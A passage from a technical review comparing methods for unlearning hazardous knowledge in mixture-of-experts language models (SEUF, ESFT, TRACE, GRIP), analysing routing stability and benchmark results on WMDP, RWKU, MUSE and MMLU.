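Routing can also change because the router's own weights change. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning run in which the share of nearly idle experts in one layer rose from 0.5% to 22% within 20 steps. Putting the router's original weights back almost restored the balance, and freezing the router from the start prevented the problem. These figures measure how evenly the experts share the work, which can stay constant while individual tokens change experts. Unlike some unlearning methods, reinforcement learning also has no term designed to distort hidden states.

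### Measuring the shift

Zhu and colleagues measure the shift by routing stability. For each text x in a set Q, they compare the experts that a layer chose before unlearning with those it chooses afterwards:

$$RS = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{x \in Q}\frac{|S_{\text{before}}(x) \cap S_{\text{after}}(x)|}{|S_{\text{before}}(x) \cup S_{\text{after}}(x)|}$$

Stability is the number of experts a layer chose both before and after unlearning, divided by the number it chose at either time, averaged over the layers. If a layer chose eight experts each time and four are the same, the two sets contain 12 different experts, so the layer's stability is 4/12 = 0.33. With five in common it would be 5/11 = 0.45, and with seven it would be 7/9 = 0.78. Two random sets of eight out of 128 would score about 0.03. The measure ignores the router's weights, so losing the eighth-ranked expert counts as much as losing the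 first.

The experiments used four methods to unlearn WMDP's cybersecurity material and the MUSE news articles from Qwen3-30B-A3B. One method, KL, combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on retain-set text. The model scored about 70% on MMLU before unlearning.

| Method | Stability, WMDP | Stability, MUSE | MMLU after WMDP unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.21 | 0.26 | 32% |
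| KL | 0.42 | 0.32 | 35% |
| RMU | 0.43 | 0.37 | 35% |
| NPO | 0.45 | 0.43 | 48% |

A stability of 0.21 means that typically fewer than three of the eight experts stayed the same, and 0.45 means about five did. Stability and MMLU rise together in the table, but NPO also removed less knowledge, with a WMDP score that stayed at 33% while the other methods lowered it to 26–28%.

Zhu and colleagues repeated the RMU run with frozen routers. Stability rose from 0.43 to 0.57, but about three quarters of the original loss remained. MMLU ended at 32%, compared with 35% without the freeze. So in this model, too, most of the shift seems to come from altered inputs to the routers. This estimate is rough, because freezing the routers pushes all of the unlearning into the experts and may disturb the hidden states more than an ordinary run would.

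These figures measure a different effect from the overlap that Zhuang and colleagues tracked. Zhuang and colleagues used forget-set text, so their falling overlap means that the model sent hazardous material to different experts. Zhu and colleagues calculate stability on retain-set text, where a fall means that unlearning has disturbed the handling of ordinary material. Neither implies the other. For example, a model could send every cybersecurity token to new experts and still have a stability of 1 if ordinary text kept its old ones. The values of 0.21 to 0.45 are therefore evidence that unlearning disturbed the routing of ordinary text, but they don't show whether hazardous questions went to different experts.

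A shift in routing on forget-set text is also not necessarily a failure. Zhu and colleagues concede that there is no reason to expect a model trained without the forget set to route text as the original did. Overlap in expert selection also cannot show whether the old experts still hold the knowledge.

### How the shift damages general ability

Zhuang and colleagues attribute the damage to the experts that the router newly selects. A token directly trains only the experts that process it. Once the router sends hacking texts to expert 3 instead of expert 1, the forget loss stops changing expert 1 and starts to degrade expert 3, which may contain no knowledge of hacking but be useful for other subjects. If the router keeps switching, the damage spreads across many experts while the original ones retain much of their knowledge. This fits the falling overlap and the falling MMLU scores, though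 they didn't check whether the newly selected experts were the ones that had lost useful abilities.

Zhu and colleagues put more weight on ordinary text being sent to experts poorly suited to it. Repairing only the routers helps distinguish the two accounts, because it should help little if the experts themselves are ruined. When they recalculated only the routers' weights after an RMU run, the MMLU score was 66% instead of 35%, close to the original 70%. This is the best evidence that misrouting causes much of the harm, at least for RMU on this model.

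Stability is still an unreliable guide to general ability. Another of their experiments used a soft penalty meant to keep the routers' choices steady. Updating one expert gave a stability of 0.89 and an MMLU score of 58%. Updating all the active experts gave almost the same stability, 0.88, but only 47% on MMLU. The 11-point difference must come mostly from something that stability doesn't measure, probably damage to the experts.

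There is also an explanation that doesn't need any shift. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, split up the gradient that gradient difference gives to a single expert:

$$\nabla = -\,p^{f}\,\bar g^{f} + \lambda\,p^{r}\,\bar g^{r}$$

Here $p^f$ and $p^r$ are the fractions of forget-set and retain-set tokens routed to the expert, and $\bar g^f$ and $\bar g^r$ are the average gradients of the prediction error on those tokens. If the router sends 30% of forget-set tokens but only 3% of retain-set tokens to an expert, then with λ = 1 and average gradients of equal size, the forget term is ten times as large as the retain term. This imbalance can't arise in a dense model. Raising λ helps preserve this expert, but it also further restricts changes to experts that retain-set text already protects well.

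Xie and colleagues found that unlearning results depend heavily on the retain set. When they replaced their usual general Wikipedia text with biology and cybersecurity texts, whose routing is closer to that of the forget set, plain gradient difference did about as well as their own corrected method. Some of the collapse that researchers attribute to the architecture may therefore be due to unsuitable retain data.

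They also restricted gradient difference to the experts that forget-set text used unusually often. On Qwen1.5-MoE, this alone raised post-unlearning MMLU from 23% to 57%, and strengthening the retain loss for those experts added only one more point. This suggests that changing too many parameters did more harm than protecting those experts too weakly. But the restriction froze the routers, the attention layers and every other expert together, so it doesn't show which of these had lowered MMLU when they were trained.

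### Does a change of expert matter in itself?

Unlearning changes both the experts and the routing, so their effects are hard to separate. A method from quantisation research can separate them. Sakthivel and colleagues recorded the experts that the 4-bit version of OLMoE chose at about 120,000 token positions, then made the full-precision model use the same ones. On average, quantisation had changed 0.53 of the eight experts chosen per token. Using these choices with the full-precision weights raised the prediction error from 2.2767 to 2.2790, while quantisation had raised it to 2.3633. The change in routing therefore accounted for only 2.7% of the increase. As a control, they replayed the full-precision model's own choices in the same way, and the error did not change.

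Most of the swaps were between the eighth- and ninth-ranked experts, which the researchers think do nearly the same job. Protecting the routers from quantisation led to fewer swaps but slightly worse predictions. Similarly, freezing the routers in Zhu and colleagues' experiment raised stability without improving MMLU scores.

Other studies also find that many swaps are harmless, but they report a larger total effect. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026), compressing OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B to 4 bits changed the set of experts in 40% to 57% of cases. Routing accounted for only 7% to 15% of the changed predictions. At 8 bits, it accounted for 48% to 66%, but presumably of far fewer changed predictions.

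Gu (2026), in *Detecting a Route Flip Is Easier Than Knowing Whether to Fix It*, quantised the stored results that attention reuses from earlier tokens, without changing the routers. About 31% of the damage to OLMoE came through routing. This is higher than Sakthivel and colleagues' 2.7% partly because the methods differ. Gu restored the original routes in the quantised model and measured how much it improved, while Sakthivel and colleagues moved the altered routes into the intact model and measured how much of the damage this reproduced. In a rerun, the first method gave 23% and the second about 12%.

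Gu also found that swaps could have large effects on OLMoE's predictions even though the average effect was small, because some made the predictions worse and others made them better. *SRA-MoE* likewise reports that many routing changes under quantisation barely affect the output, while some affect it substantially.

These results are a good reason not to treat every change of expert as damage, but they involve much smaller routing shifts than unlearning causes. By Zhu and colleagues' measure, routing stability at 4 bits is about 0.89 for OLMoE and 0.83 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. After unlearning with gradient difference, Qwen3-30B-A3B was at 0.21, with more than five of its eight selected experts replaced. That many swaps can't be limited to the lowest-ranked experts, and they may well affect the "standing committee" that handles text of every kind. The replay test would work here too, by running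 the original weights with the unlearned model's choices of experts and measuring MMLU. Neither Zhuang and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues report trying this.

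## Can unlearning be confined to a few selected experts?

If unlearning harms a model mainly by changing too many experts and routers at once, an obvious remedy is to train only a few experts and freeze the rest of the model. Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed the first method of this kind in *UOE*, and claimed in the paper's full title that unlearning one expert is enough. In the 2025 published version, Zhuang and colleagues turned the title into a question and renamed the method SEUF (Selected-Expert Unlearning Framework).

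### How SEUF works

SEUF starts with a search for the expert that forget-set text relies on most. The researchers run a sample of the forget set through the original model and give each expert i an affinity score, which is its average router weight:

$$s_i = \frac{m_{i,1} + \dots + m_{i,Z}}{Z}, \qquad m_{i,j} = \frac{1}{L_j}\sum_{t \,\in\, \text{text } j} g_{i,t}$$

Z is the number of texts in the sample, and $m_{i,j}$ is expert i's average weight over the $L_j$ tokens of text j. The router gives expert i a weight of $g_{i,t}$ on token t, which is zero if it doesn't choose that expert. The score can rank experts differently from a simple count. An expert chosen for 50% of tokens with a weight of 0.4 scores 0.2, while an expert chosen for 80% of tokens with a weight of 0.1 scores 0.08.

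The score ignores the size of an expert's output, but Zhuang and colleagues found that including the output did not change the ranking in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The choice of sample matters a little more. They found that the top six experts in each layer for two samples of the WMDP forget set had 94% and 85% overlap with those for the full set.

By default, the expert with the highest score in the whole model becomes the targeted expert. Training then updates only this expert and its router, which in Qwen1.5-MoE comes to about 0.06% of the parameters, or 8.6 million out of 14.3 billion. SEUF works with any forget loss and retain loss, and adds a third term called the anchor loss:

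$$\min_{\theta}\; \ell_f + \lambda\,\ell_r + \alpha\,L_{\text{anchor}}, \qquad L_{\text{anchor}} = \lVert g - a \rVert^2$$

Here g lists the router's weights for all the experts in the layer, and a is a list with 1 for the targeted expert and 0 for the others. The purpose is to keep the router selecting the targeted expert until unlearning has changed it.

In the earlier layer, the four experts have scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.9 and −1.0. If the softmax covers all four, as in Zhuang and colleagues' version, experts 1 and 2 run with weights of 0.57 and 0.21. With expert 1 as the target, the anchor loss is (0.57 − 1)² + 0.21² = 0.23. Training can reduce this loss by raising expert 1's weight toward 1 and lowering expert 2's toward 0, so the anchor loss also shifts the routing toward the targeted expert instead of holding it in place.

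The anchor loss seems to contribute little in practice. Zhuang and colleagues tested it with gradient ascent on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, using RWKU's famous people as the forget set. The model scored 54.4% on MMLU without the anchor loss and 54.9% with it, and it forgot the tested facts completely either way. Raising α to 100 or 1,000 made almost no difference.

The targeted expert might stay selected anyway because SEUF changes nothing in the layers below it, so the router in its layer receives the same hidden states as before. Only a change to that router's own weights can then stop it from selecting the expert. Routing in later layers can still shift.

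### What SEUF gains

Zhuang and colleagues added SEUF to the unlearning methods that had badly damaged both of their mixture-of-experts models. The table gives percentage scores on WMDP's cybersecurity questions and on MMLU, first without SEUF and then with it. Before unlearning, Qwen1.5-MoE scored 41.9% on WMDP and 59.8% on MMLU, and DeepSeek-V2-Lite scored 38.0% and 55.5%.

| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE, WMDP | Qwen1.5-MoE, MMLU | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, WMDP | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, MMLU |
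|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 29.5 → 29.9 | 33.9 → 50.1 | 24.6 → 27.0 | 31.5 → 51.0 |
| NPO | 34.5 → 32.0 | 46.1 → 54.7 | 32.0 → 29.0 | 47.0 → 47.9 |
| RMU | 26.1 → 25.4 | 35.6 → 53.5 | 25.3 → 28.6 | 45.4 → 54.2 |

The benefit is clearest with RMU on Qwen1.5-MoE, where the MMLU score was 18 points higher at nearly the same level of forgetting. With gradient difference, the same model gained even more on MMLU, from 29.7% to 53.0%, and also forgot more. The gains on DeepSeek-V2-Lite are less consistent. With NPO, it gained less than a point, and with RMU, it kept more general ability but also more cybersecurity knowledge.

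On RWKU, where the ideal score is zero, RMU cut Qwen1.5-MoE's score from 42.4% to 2.0% but damaged the model so badly that it scored only 24.2% on MMLU. With SEUF, the RWKU score was 7.2% and the MMLU score was 59.8%, the same as before unlearning. SEUF had less room to improve the results for DeepSeek-V2-Lite on this test, because most of the ordinary methods had barely damaged that model.

Each of these experiments ran only once, but another group has since reproduced the main result. Zhu and colleagues applied RMU to Qwen1.5-MoE and got 38% on MMLU without SEUF and 53% with it. On the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, SEUF added 5 to 23 points, depending on the unlearning method. The best of these scores was 58%, below the 70% they list as a reference for a dense model after unlearning.

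The small number of trained parameters doesn't fully explain the gain. Zhuang and colleagues also tried gradient ascent with LoRA, which freezes the model and trains small added matrices, here in every layer. LoRA trained less than 1% of the parameters, yet MMLU accuracy fell to 26.9% on Qwen1.5-MoE and 23.0% on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, about the level of guessing. LoRA still trained about 15 times as many parameters as SEUF, but the result suggests that a small change spread through the whole network can do as much harm as a large one.

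### Does it matter which expert is trained?

SEUF's success doesn't prove that the targeted expert stored the knowledge. Zhuang and colleagues tested the choice of expert by running RMU again on a random one.

| | Qwen1.5-MoE, WMDP | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, WMDP | Qwen1.5-MoE, RWKU | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, RWKU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget score, original model | 41.9 | 38.0 | 42.4 | 53.8 |
| Forget score, targeted expert | 25.4 | 28.6 | 7.2 | 1.3 |
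| Forget score, random expert | 35.1 | 27.2 | 21.1 | 11.8 |
| MMLU, targeted expert | 53.5 | 54.2 | 59.8 | 53.9 |
| MMLU, random expert | 59.5 | 51.8 | 59.2 | 51.8 |

On three of the four tests, the model forgot much more with the targeted expert than with a random one. The exception was WMDP on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, where the model forgot slightly more with the random expert, scoring 27.2% against 28.6% with the targeted one. WMDP has about 2,000 cybersecurity questions, so a gap of this size could easily be chance. But if the method depended on finding the expert with the knowledge, the targeted expert should have clearly beaten the random one, as it did on Qwen1.5-MoE. Its only advantage here was an MMLU score 2.4 points higher.

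Roughly three quarters of SEUF's improvement over ordinary RMU on DeepSeek-V2-Lite came from confining the training to one expert, whichever expert it was. After WMDP unlearning, the model scored 45.4% on MMLU with ordinary RMU, 51.8% with training confined to a randomly chosen expert, and 54.2% with training confined to the targeted expert.

Under RMU, an expert with no relevant knowledge could produce forgetting, because the forget loss only requires hidden states on forget-set text to end up near a random vector. The expert can achieve this by adding a large, meaningless vector to the hidden state of each hacking-text token it receives, which prevents later layers from using what the rest of the model knows. It only needs to receive enough of these tokens. If the control included the anchor loss, which trains the router to favour whichever expert the researcher names, even a randomly chosen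 expert would have received more of them.

On this reading, the targeted expert works better on Qwen1.5-MoE because forget-set text already passes through it. This shows that the model uses the expert to process that text, but it is only weak evidence that the expert stores the knowledge. A more direct test of storage would be to delete the expert without any training and ask the WMDP questions again. If the expert stored most of the knowledge, the score should fall sharply.

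Another of their experiments also makes it hard to believe that the knowledge sits in one expert. Zhuang and colleagues took the highest-scoring expert from each layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, ranked these experts by affinity and trained them one at a time on RWKU until the model had forgotten about equally much. They report the results for seven of them:

| Affinity score of the trained expert | 0.211 | 0.196 | 0.170 | 0.112 | 0.094 | 0.084 | 0.062 |
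|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU after unlearning (%) | 54.9 | 54.8 | 54.5 | 54.5 | 54.4 | 42.6 | 23.6 |

Five experts in five layers did about equally well, although the fifth had less than half the affinity of the first. Zhuang and colleagues conclude that a researcher should choose an expert with a high enough score, which seems right. The model apparently has many places where changing one expert can block the same facts. Every expert in the table comes from a different layer, so it's unclear whether low affinity or the choice of layer causes the collapse at the low end.

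### One expert or several?

Zhuang and colleagues claim that training one expert is best, based on a comparison with larger groups. They trained the top one, three or six experts with gradient ascent and compared MMLU scores at similar levels of forgetting. The groups came either from a single layer or from anywhere in the model.

| Experts trained | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, MMLU after WMDP unlearning | Qwen1.5-MoE, MMLU after RWKU unlearning |
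|---|---|---|
| Top expert only | 51.0 | 57.1 |
| Top 3, different layers | 28.5 | 42.2 |
| Top 6, different layers | 25.7 | 38.7 |
| Top 6, same layer | 46.5 | 25.7 |
| Top expert and 4 shared experts | 35.5 | 24.5 |

Training the top three experts of a single layer in Qwen1.5-MoE gave 37.0%. In these results, training one expert works better than training any larger group, and shared experts look like especially bad targets. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, adding four shared experts to the top expert lowered the result by about 15 points, whereas adding five routed experts from the same layer lowered it by less than 5. This is expected because every token uses the shared experts, whatever its subject.

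Zhuang and colleagues suggest that changes within one layer partly cancel out, while changes in several layers disrupt different levels of processing. That fits DeepSeek-V2-Lite, where groups of experts from several layers did far more damage than groups from a single layer. But in Qwen1.5-MoE, six experts in one layer did more harm than six spread over the model.

The comparison also conflicts with other results in the same paper. ESFT, a fine-tuning method for mixture-of-experts models, ranks the experts in every layer by affinity and trains just enough of the top ones for their combined affinity to pass a threshold. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, it trained 2.86% of the parameters, equivalent to roughly 50 experts. After ESFT with gradient ascent on WMDP, the model scored 27.4% on WMDP and 51.1% on MMLU, nearly the same as SEUF's 27.0% and 51.0%. If training six experts in different layers is enough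 to wreck the model, training about 50 should have wrecked it too. A likely explanation is the learning rate, since one that suits a single expert may be too high for six.

The two methods also performed about equally well on Mixtral, which scored 52.3% on WMDP and 68.9% on MMLU before unlearning. ESFT lowered these scores to 25.7% and 63.9%, and SEUF lowered them to 26.1% and 63.6%. SEUF did clearly better only on Qwen1.5-MoE, which scored 50.1% on MMLU after SEUF and 45.1% after ESFT. On the other two models, SEUF's advantage is that it trains far fewer parameters, 0.41% of Mixtral's compared with 14% for ESFT.

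Two papers from 2026 argue that changing one expert is not enough. Xie and colleagues argue that a single expert has too little capacity for unlearning when several experts handle the forget set. Reaching the same level of forgetting then requires training that expert for longer or with a higher learning rate, which harms its other functions. Zhu and colleagues argue that the knowledge survives in the other experts that the model originally used for the topic, citing an attack that sends questions back to those experts. Jin and colleagues similarly concluded from their own method that some hazardous knowledge remains in the original experts, the attention layers and the shared experts.

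*MoE Lens* (2025) examined both the routing and the experts' contributions to the output in DeepSeekMoE, which runs 6 of 64 routed experts per layer, and found that the model relies mostly on a few of them. This makes it more plausible that changing a few experts can have a large effect. But those experts may be a "standing committee" used for every subject, so the finding doesn't show that they hold the knowledge of a particular topic.

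### Uneven protection from the retain set

Training several experts also runs into the imbalance that Xie and colleagues found in gradient difference, where the forget and retain losses act on an expert in proportion to how much each set's text uses it. This follows from the way the losses are averaged. An expert's parameters affect the error on a token if the router sends the token to that expert. (This is a slight simplification, because attention passes an expert's output on to later tokens.) If $n_f$ of the $N_f$ forget-set tokens use expert e, the forget part of its gradient, apart from the sign, is

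$$\frac{1}{N_f}\sum_{t\,\in\, e}\nabla \ell_t \;=\; \frac{n_f}{N_f}\cdot\frac{1}{n_f}\sum_{t\,\in\, e}\nabla \ell_t \;=\; p^f\,\bar g^f$$

The sums run over the tokens that use $e$, $p^f$ is their share of all forget-set tokens, and $\bar g^f$ is their average gradient. The same steps for the retain set give $\lambda\,p^r\,\bar g^r$.

The value of λ that balances forgetting and preservation in one expert can be wrong for another. Suppose the router sends 40% of forget-set tokens but only 2% of retain-set tokens to one expert. If the average gradients are equally large and λ is 1, the push to forget is 0.40 and the push to preserve is 0.02. Setting λ to 20 balances them, because 20 × 0.02 = 0.40. Now suppose a second expert receives 10% of both kinds of tokens. Its two pushes were balanced at 0.10 when λ was 1, but with λ at 20 the push to preserve is 2.0, or 20 times the push to forget. The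 second expert will therefore retain nearly all its information about the hazardous topic.

Xie and colleagues call this the forget-retain routing mismatch. Their method, TRACE (Targeted Routing-Aware Calibration of Experts), first selects experts whose share of forget-set tokens is unusually high. It uses a standard rule for outliers, in which $Q_1$ and $Q_3$ are the first and third quartiles of $p^f$ over all the model's experts:

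$$p^f \;\ge\; Q_3 + 1.5\,(Q_3 - Q_1)$$

If a quarter of the experts each process less than 3% of the forget-set tokens and another quarter each process more than 11%, the threshold is 11 + 1.5 × 8 = 23%. The number of selected experts therefore depends on how concentrated the routing is. A weakness of the rule is that it uses only forget-set text. An expert that processes many tokens on every subject can exceed the threshold as easily as one that specialises in hacking, so TRACE may well select members of the "standing committee".

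Training then updates only the selected experts and leaves the routers frozen. To protect these experts better, TRACE gives each retain-set token i a weight $\alpha_i$ of at least 1 and multiplies the token's loss by it. The weights minimise

$$\Big\lVert \frac{M^{\top}\alpha}{N_r} - p^f \Big\rVert^2 + \gamma\,\lVert \alpha - 1 \rVert^2$$

where M records which retain-set tokens use which selected experts. The first term brings each expert's weighted share of retain-set tokens closer to its share of forget-set tokens. The second keeps the weights near 1. In the example, 20 out of 1,000 retain-set tokens use the first expert. Giving each of them a weight of 20 raises the expert's weighted share from 2% to 40% and leaves all the other tokens as they were.

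The published formula, however, would hardly change the weights. With γ = 0.1, the smallest value that Xie and colleagues tested, the best weight for the 20 tokens in this example is about 1.004. Perhaps their code scales the two terms differently, since reweighting had a large effect in one of their experiments.

### How TRACE compares with SEUF

Xie and colleagues used gradient difference to remove cybersecurity and biology knowledge together, with general Wikipedia text as the retain set. The table also includes a version of TRACE that selects experts but doesn't reweight the retain set. All scores are percentages.

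| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE: cyber | biology | MMLU | DeepSeek-V2-Lite: cyber | biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.4 | 65.4 | 59.5 | 39.5 | 58.6 | 56.7 |
| Gradient difference, no selection | 26.6 | 24.7 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 32.7 | 37.2 |
| SEUF | 25.5 | 26.7 | 49.2 | 30.5 | 26.0 | 45.5 |
| ESFT | 30.0 | 26.6 | 53.2 | 25.9 | 24.0 | 51.0 |
| TRACE, selection only | 28.1 | 25.1 | 57.3 | 25.7 | 24.2 | 53.4 |
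| TRACE | 27.5 | 26.6 | 58.2 | 26.5 | 26.2 | 55.4 |

TRACE reduced both models' accuracy on the hazardous questions to near chance and lowered their MMLU scores by only about one point, a much better balance between unlearning and general performance than SEUF achieved. On both DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen1.5-MoE, nearly all of the benefit came from the selection of experts, and this held when Xie and colleagues replaced gradient difference with NPO.

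The comparison may be unfair to SEUF. Removing two subjects at once is hard for a method that changes a single expert. Xie and colleagues also used a learning rate of 0.0002 for SEUF, four times the rate for TRACE. They describe 0.0002 as SEUF's original setting, but Zhuang and colleagues report using 0.0001. Too high a rate would reduce the model's general ability regardless of how many experts SEUF changes.

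Results from the third model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, are weaker evidence for using several experts. The task, from the MUSE benchmark, was to remove knowledge of the Harry Potter books. Qwen3 already contained a good deal of this knowledge, so Xie and colleagues skipped MUSE's usual first step of training the model on the books.

| Method | Continues passages from the books | Answers questions about the books | Answers retain-set questions |
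|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 15.9 | 45.8 | 62.5 |
| SEUF | 0.3 | 11.4 | 55.5 |
| ESFT | 0.0 | 26.6 | 58.7 |
| TRACE, selection only | 0.0 | 7.4 | 55.2 |
| TRACE | 0.0 | 10.7 | 66.0 |

With one expert, SEUF removed nearly as much as TRACE did with several, so a single expert evidently had enough capacity for this task. TRACE's lead is on the retain-set questions, where it even beat the original model. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the model learning new facts during unlearning from the retain set, a Harry Potter fan wiki. The higher score is therefore partly due to new learning and is weaker evidence that TRACE preserved existing knowledge. TRACE also did worse on the test of whether an outsider could tell that the books were in the training data, where the ideal score is zero. It scored 20.7, compared with 11.2 for SEUF and 10.4 for ESFT.

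### When do several experts help?

SEUF and TRACE differ in much more than the number of experts, including whether the router is trained. Zhu and colleagues' experiment with a soft penalty on the routers, as in SEUF, allows a cleaner comparison. Using RMU on Qwen3-30B-A3B, they trained either the single top expert or all the active ones. They also ran both versions with a hard constraint that blocks most changes to retain-set routing, in place of the penalty. All four models ended between 24% and 27% on WMDP. Their MMLU scores were:

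| | One expert | All active experts |
|---|---|---|
| Soft penalty on the routers | 58 | 47 |
| Hard constraint on the routers | 60 | 65 |

Training one expert worked better under the soft penalty, but training all of them worked better by 5 points under the hard constraint. Zhuang and colleagues could therefore be right that one expert works best with SEUF, even if this isn't true of expert-level unlearning in general. Training more experts seems to help only if something else protects the model's performance on ordinary text. Zhu and colleagues' method uses the hard constraint for this, while TRACE uses a retain loss and a strict selection of experts.

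The right number of experts should also depend on how the model divides its knowledge among them. Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on a much smaller scale in *From Facts to Personas*, which shares an author with SEUF. They added three small experts to each layer of Llama-3-8B, a dense model, and trained them to imitate 15 characters, including Fred Flintstone. Then they tried to remove two of the characters. They measured how much the model's answers overlapped with answers written in character. The model had scored 14.9% on this measure before it learned the roles.

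With ordinary training, the three experts became nearly interchangeable. Forcing the model to use only one of them barely changed its scores. SEUF lowered the score for the two unwanted characters only from 22.0% to 20.4%. NPO without SEUF lowered it to 6.7% without harming the scores for the other 13, so in this case the restriction to one expert prevented the forgetting.

Zeng and colleagues then trained a second version in which the router also received the character's identity. Extra losses encouraged the model to use different experts for different characters and made the experts' weights less alike. On this version, SEUF lowered the score from 23.6% to 11.4%, while scores for the other characters fell by only about one point. The results on Qwen2.5-7B were similar. The score fell from 21.0% to 19.1% when the experts overlapped, and from 23.1% to 11.8% when training had separated them.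 These experts are small add-ons to dense models, and all of them contribute to every token, so the results may not carry over to a model like Qwen3-30B-A3B. But they are the most direct evidence so far that unlearning one expert works much better when training has first made the experts store different knowledge.

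## How can routing be held steady while experts are changed?

Zhu and colleagues' method, GRIP (Geometric Routing Invariance Preservation), places a hard constraint on how unlearning may change the routers, so that retain-set text is still routed to the same experts. It does not constrain the experts themselves. This allowed them to train all the active experts without ruining the model. GRIP works with any forget loss and comes in two versions. One corrects every router update during training, and the other refits the routers after training.

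### Which router changes are harmless?

The simplest way to preserve the routing of retain-set text is to forbid any change to its scores. If the columns of X are the retain-set hidden states at one layer, and ΔW is the change to the router's matrix W, this means

$$\Delta W\,X = 0$$

This rule is stricter than necessary. For each token, a layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B selects 8 of 128 experts, but the rule also fixes the scores of the other 120, which don't affect the output as long as they stay too low for selection. The rule may also allow no change. Hidden states in this model have 2,048 dimensions, and if the retain-set states span all of them, only ΔW = 0 satisfies the equation.

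Zhu and colleagues therefore use a separate rule for each expert. Let x be a retain-set hidden state, $s_i$ the original score of expert i on it, and S(x) the set of experts that the router originally selected. The change $\Delta w_j$ to the router's row for expert j must satisfy

$$\Delta w_j \cdot x = 0 \;\text{ if } j \in S(x), \qquad \Delta w_j \cdot x \le \min_{i \in S(x)} s_i - s_j \;\text{ if } j \notin S(x)$$

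The right-hand side of the inequality is the selection margin, the amount by which expert j trails the lowest-scoring selected expert. In the earlier layer with scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.9 and −1.0 and k = 2, experts 1 and 2 must keep their scores. Expert 3 may gain up to 0.1 and expert 4 up to 2.0, and both may fall by any amount. GRIP stops slightly short of the margin to avoid ties. Within these limits, the layer selects the same experts with the same weights if x hasn't changed.

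The equality leaves the router a lot of freedom to change because each expert processes only a small part of the retain set. According to Zhu and colleagues, the states routed to a given expert typically span about 50 of the 2,048 dimensions, so that expert's row in the router can still change in nearly 2,000 directions.

### Correcting updates during training

At each training step, the unlearning method proposes an update u to an expert's row in the router. GRIP first removes the part of u that would change the expert's score on retain-set inputs that use it. If those inputs are the columns of $X_j$, the projected update is

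$$\tilde u = u - X_j\,(X_j^{\top} X_j)^{\dagger} X_j^{\top} u$$

where † stands for the pseudoinverse, which equals the ordinary inverse when one exists.

Suppose hidden states have only two dimensions and the only retain-set input using the expert is (1, 0). The proposed update is (0.3, 0.5), which would raise the expert's score on this input by 0.3. The projection changes the update to (0, 0.5), so the score on this input does not change. On a forget-set input of (0.6, 0.8), the score still rises by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, compared with 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.58 without the projection.

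The constraint protects the routing of retain-set text, but it doesn't forbid sending forget-set text to other experts. Zhu and colleagues argue that it also limits such rerouting, because the same router row scores both kinds of text. Their argument holds only to the extent that forget-set states lie in the protected directions. Routing stability covers only retain-set text, so it's unclear how much rerouting of hazardous questions remains.

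GRIP then enforces the margins on retain-set inputs that don't use the expert. Checking every input would take too long, so it draws up to about 100 at random for each update, favouring those with longer hidden-state vectors. If the update exceeds the margin on input x by an amount v, GRIP subtracts just enough of x to remove the excess:

$$\tilde u \leftarrow \tilde u - \frac{v}{\lVert x \rVert^2}\,x$$

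As published, this margin correction can undo the projection. Suppose the retain set also contains (0.8, 0.6), which isn't routed to the expert and has a margin of 0.1. The update (0, 0.5) raises the expert's score on this input by 0.30, which exceeds the margin by 0.20. Subtracting 0.20 × (0.8, 0.6) gives (−0.16, 0.38), which respects the margin but lowers the score on (1, 0) by 0.16. The router could then stop sending the expert an input that the projection was meant to protect. Projecting (0.8, 0.6) before subtracting a multiple of it would prevent this and give an update of about (0, 0.17), which satisfies both constraints. The flaw may rarely matter, because GRIP runs the margin correction only when the projected update violates a margin.

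Routing can still shift for other reasons. Zhu and colleagues enforce the rules only on the retain-set text in the current training batch, because covering the whole retain set at every step would take far too much computation. They also seem to project the gradients rather than the final updates. The optimiser, AdamW, then rescales each coordinate separately, so the result may no longer satisfy the rules. Most importantly, the hidden states keep changing as the experts change, so directions that protected a text early in training may not protect it later.

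### Refitting the routers after training

The post-training version lets unlearning run without constraints and repairs the routers afterwards. Let $\tilde W$ and $\tilde X$ be the router and the retain-set hidden states after unlearning. GRIP looks for a correction Δ that makes the new router give the old scores on the new states:

$$(\tilde W + \Delta)\,\tilde X = W X$$

The least-squares solution is

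$$\Delta = W X \tilde X^{\dagger} - \tilde W, \qquad \tilde X^{\dagger} = \tilde X^{\top}\big(\tilde X \tilde X^{\top} + \lambda I\big)^{-1}$$

with a λ of one millionth, which only keeps the calculation numerically stable.

When GRIP adds Δ to $\tilde W$, the two $\tilde W$ terms cancel. The repaired router is $W X \tilde X^{\dagger}$, which doesn't depend on what unlearning did to the router's weights. For example, an expert whose row is (1, 2) gives the retain-set inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) scores of 1 and 2. If unlearning moves the first input to (1, 0.5) and leaves the second unchanged, the new row has to be (0, 2) to keep those scores, whatever row unlearning had produced.

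Refitting therefore also tests where the forgetting happened. Zhuang and colleagues showed that training only the routers can bring WMDP scores down to chance. If only the routers had changed here, refitting them one layer after another would restore the original model, including its hazardous knowledge. But the repaired models scored between 25% and 28% on WMDP, so most of the forgetting must depend on changes outside the routers.

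The near-perfect stability of this version is less informative. In their memory calculations, Zhu and colleagues use 2,048 retain-set states, as many as there are dimensions. If those states are linearly independent, a linear map can reproduce almost any set of scores on them. GRIP accepts a layer's repair if the old and new scores have a cosine similarity above 0.95, and otherwise falls back on the training-time version. If it measures the similarity on the same states used for the fit, nearly every repair will pass. MMLU is a better test because its questions are different text from the retain set.

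### How much general ability GRIP preserves

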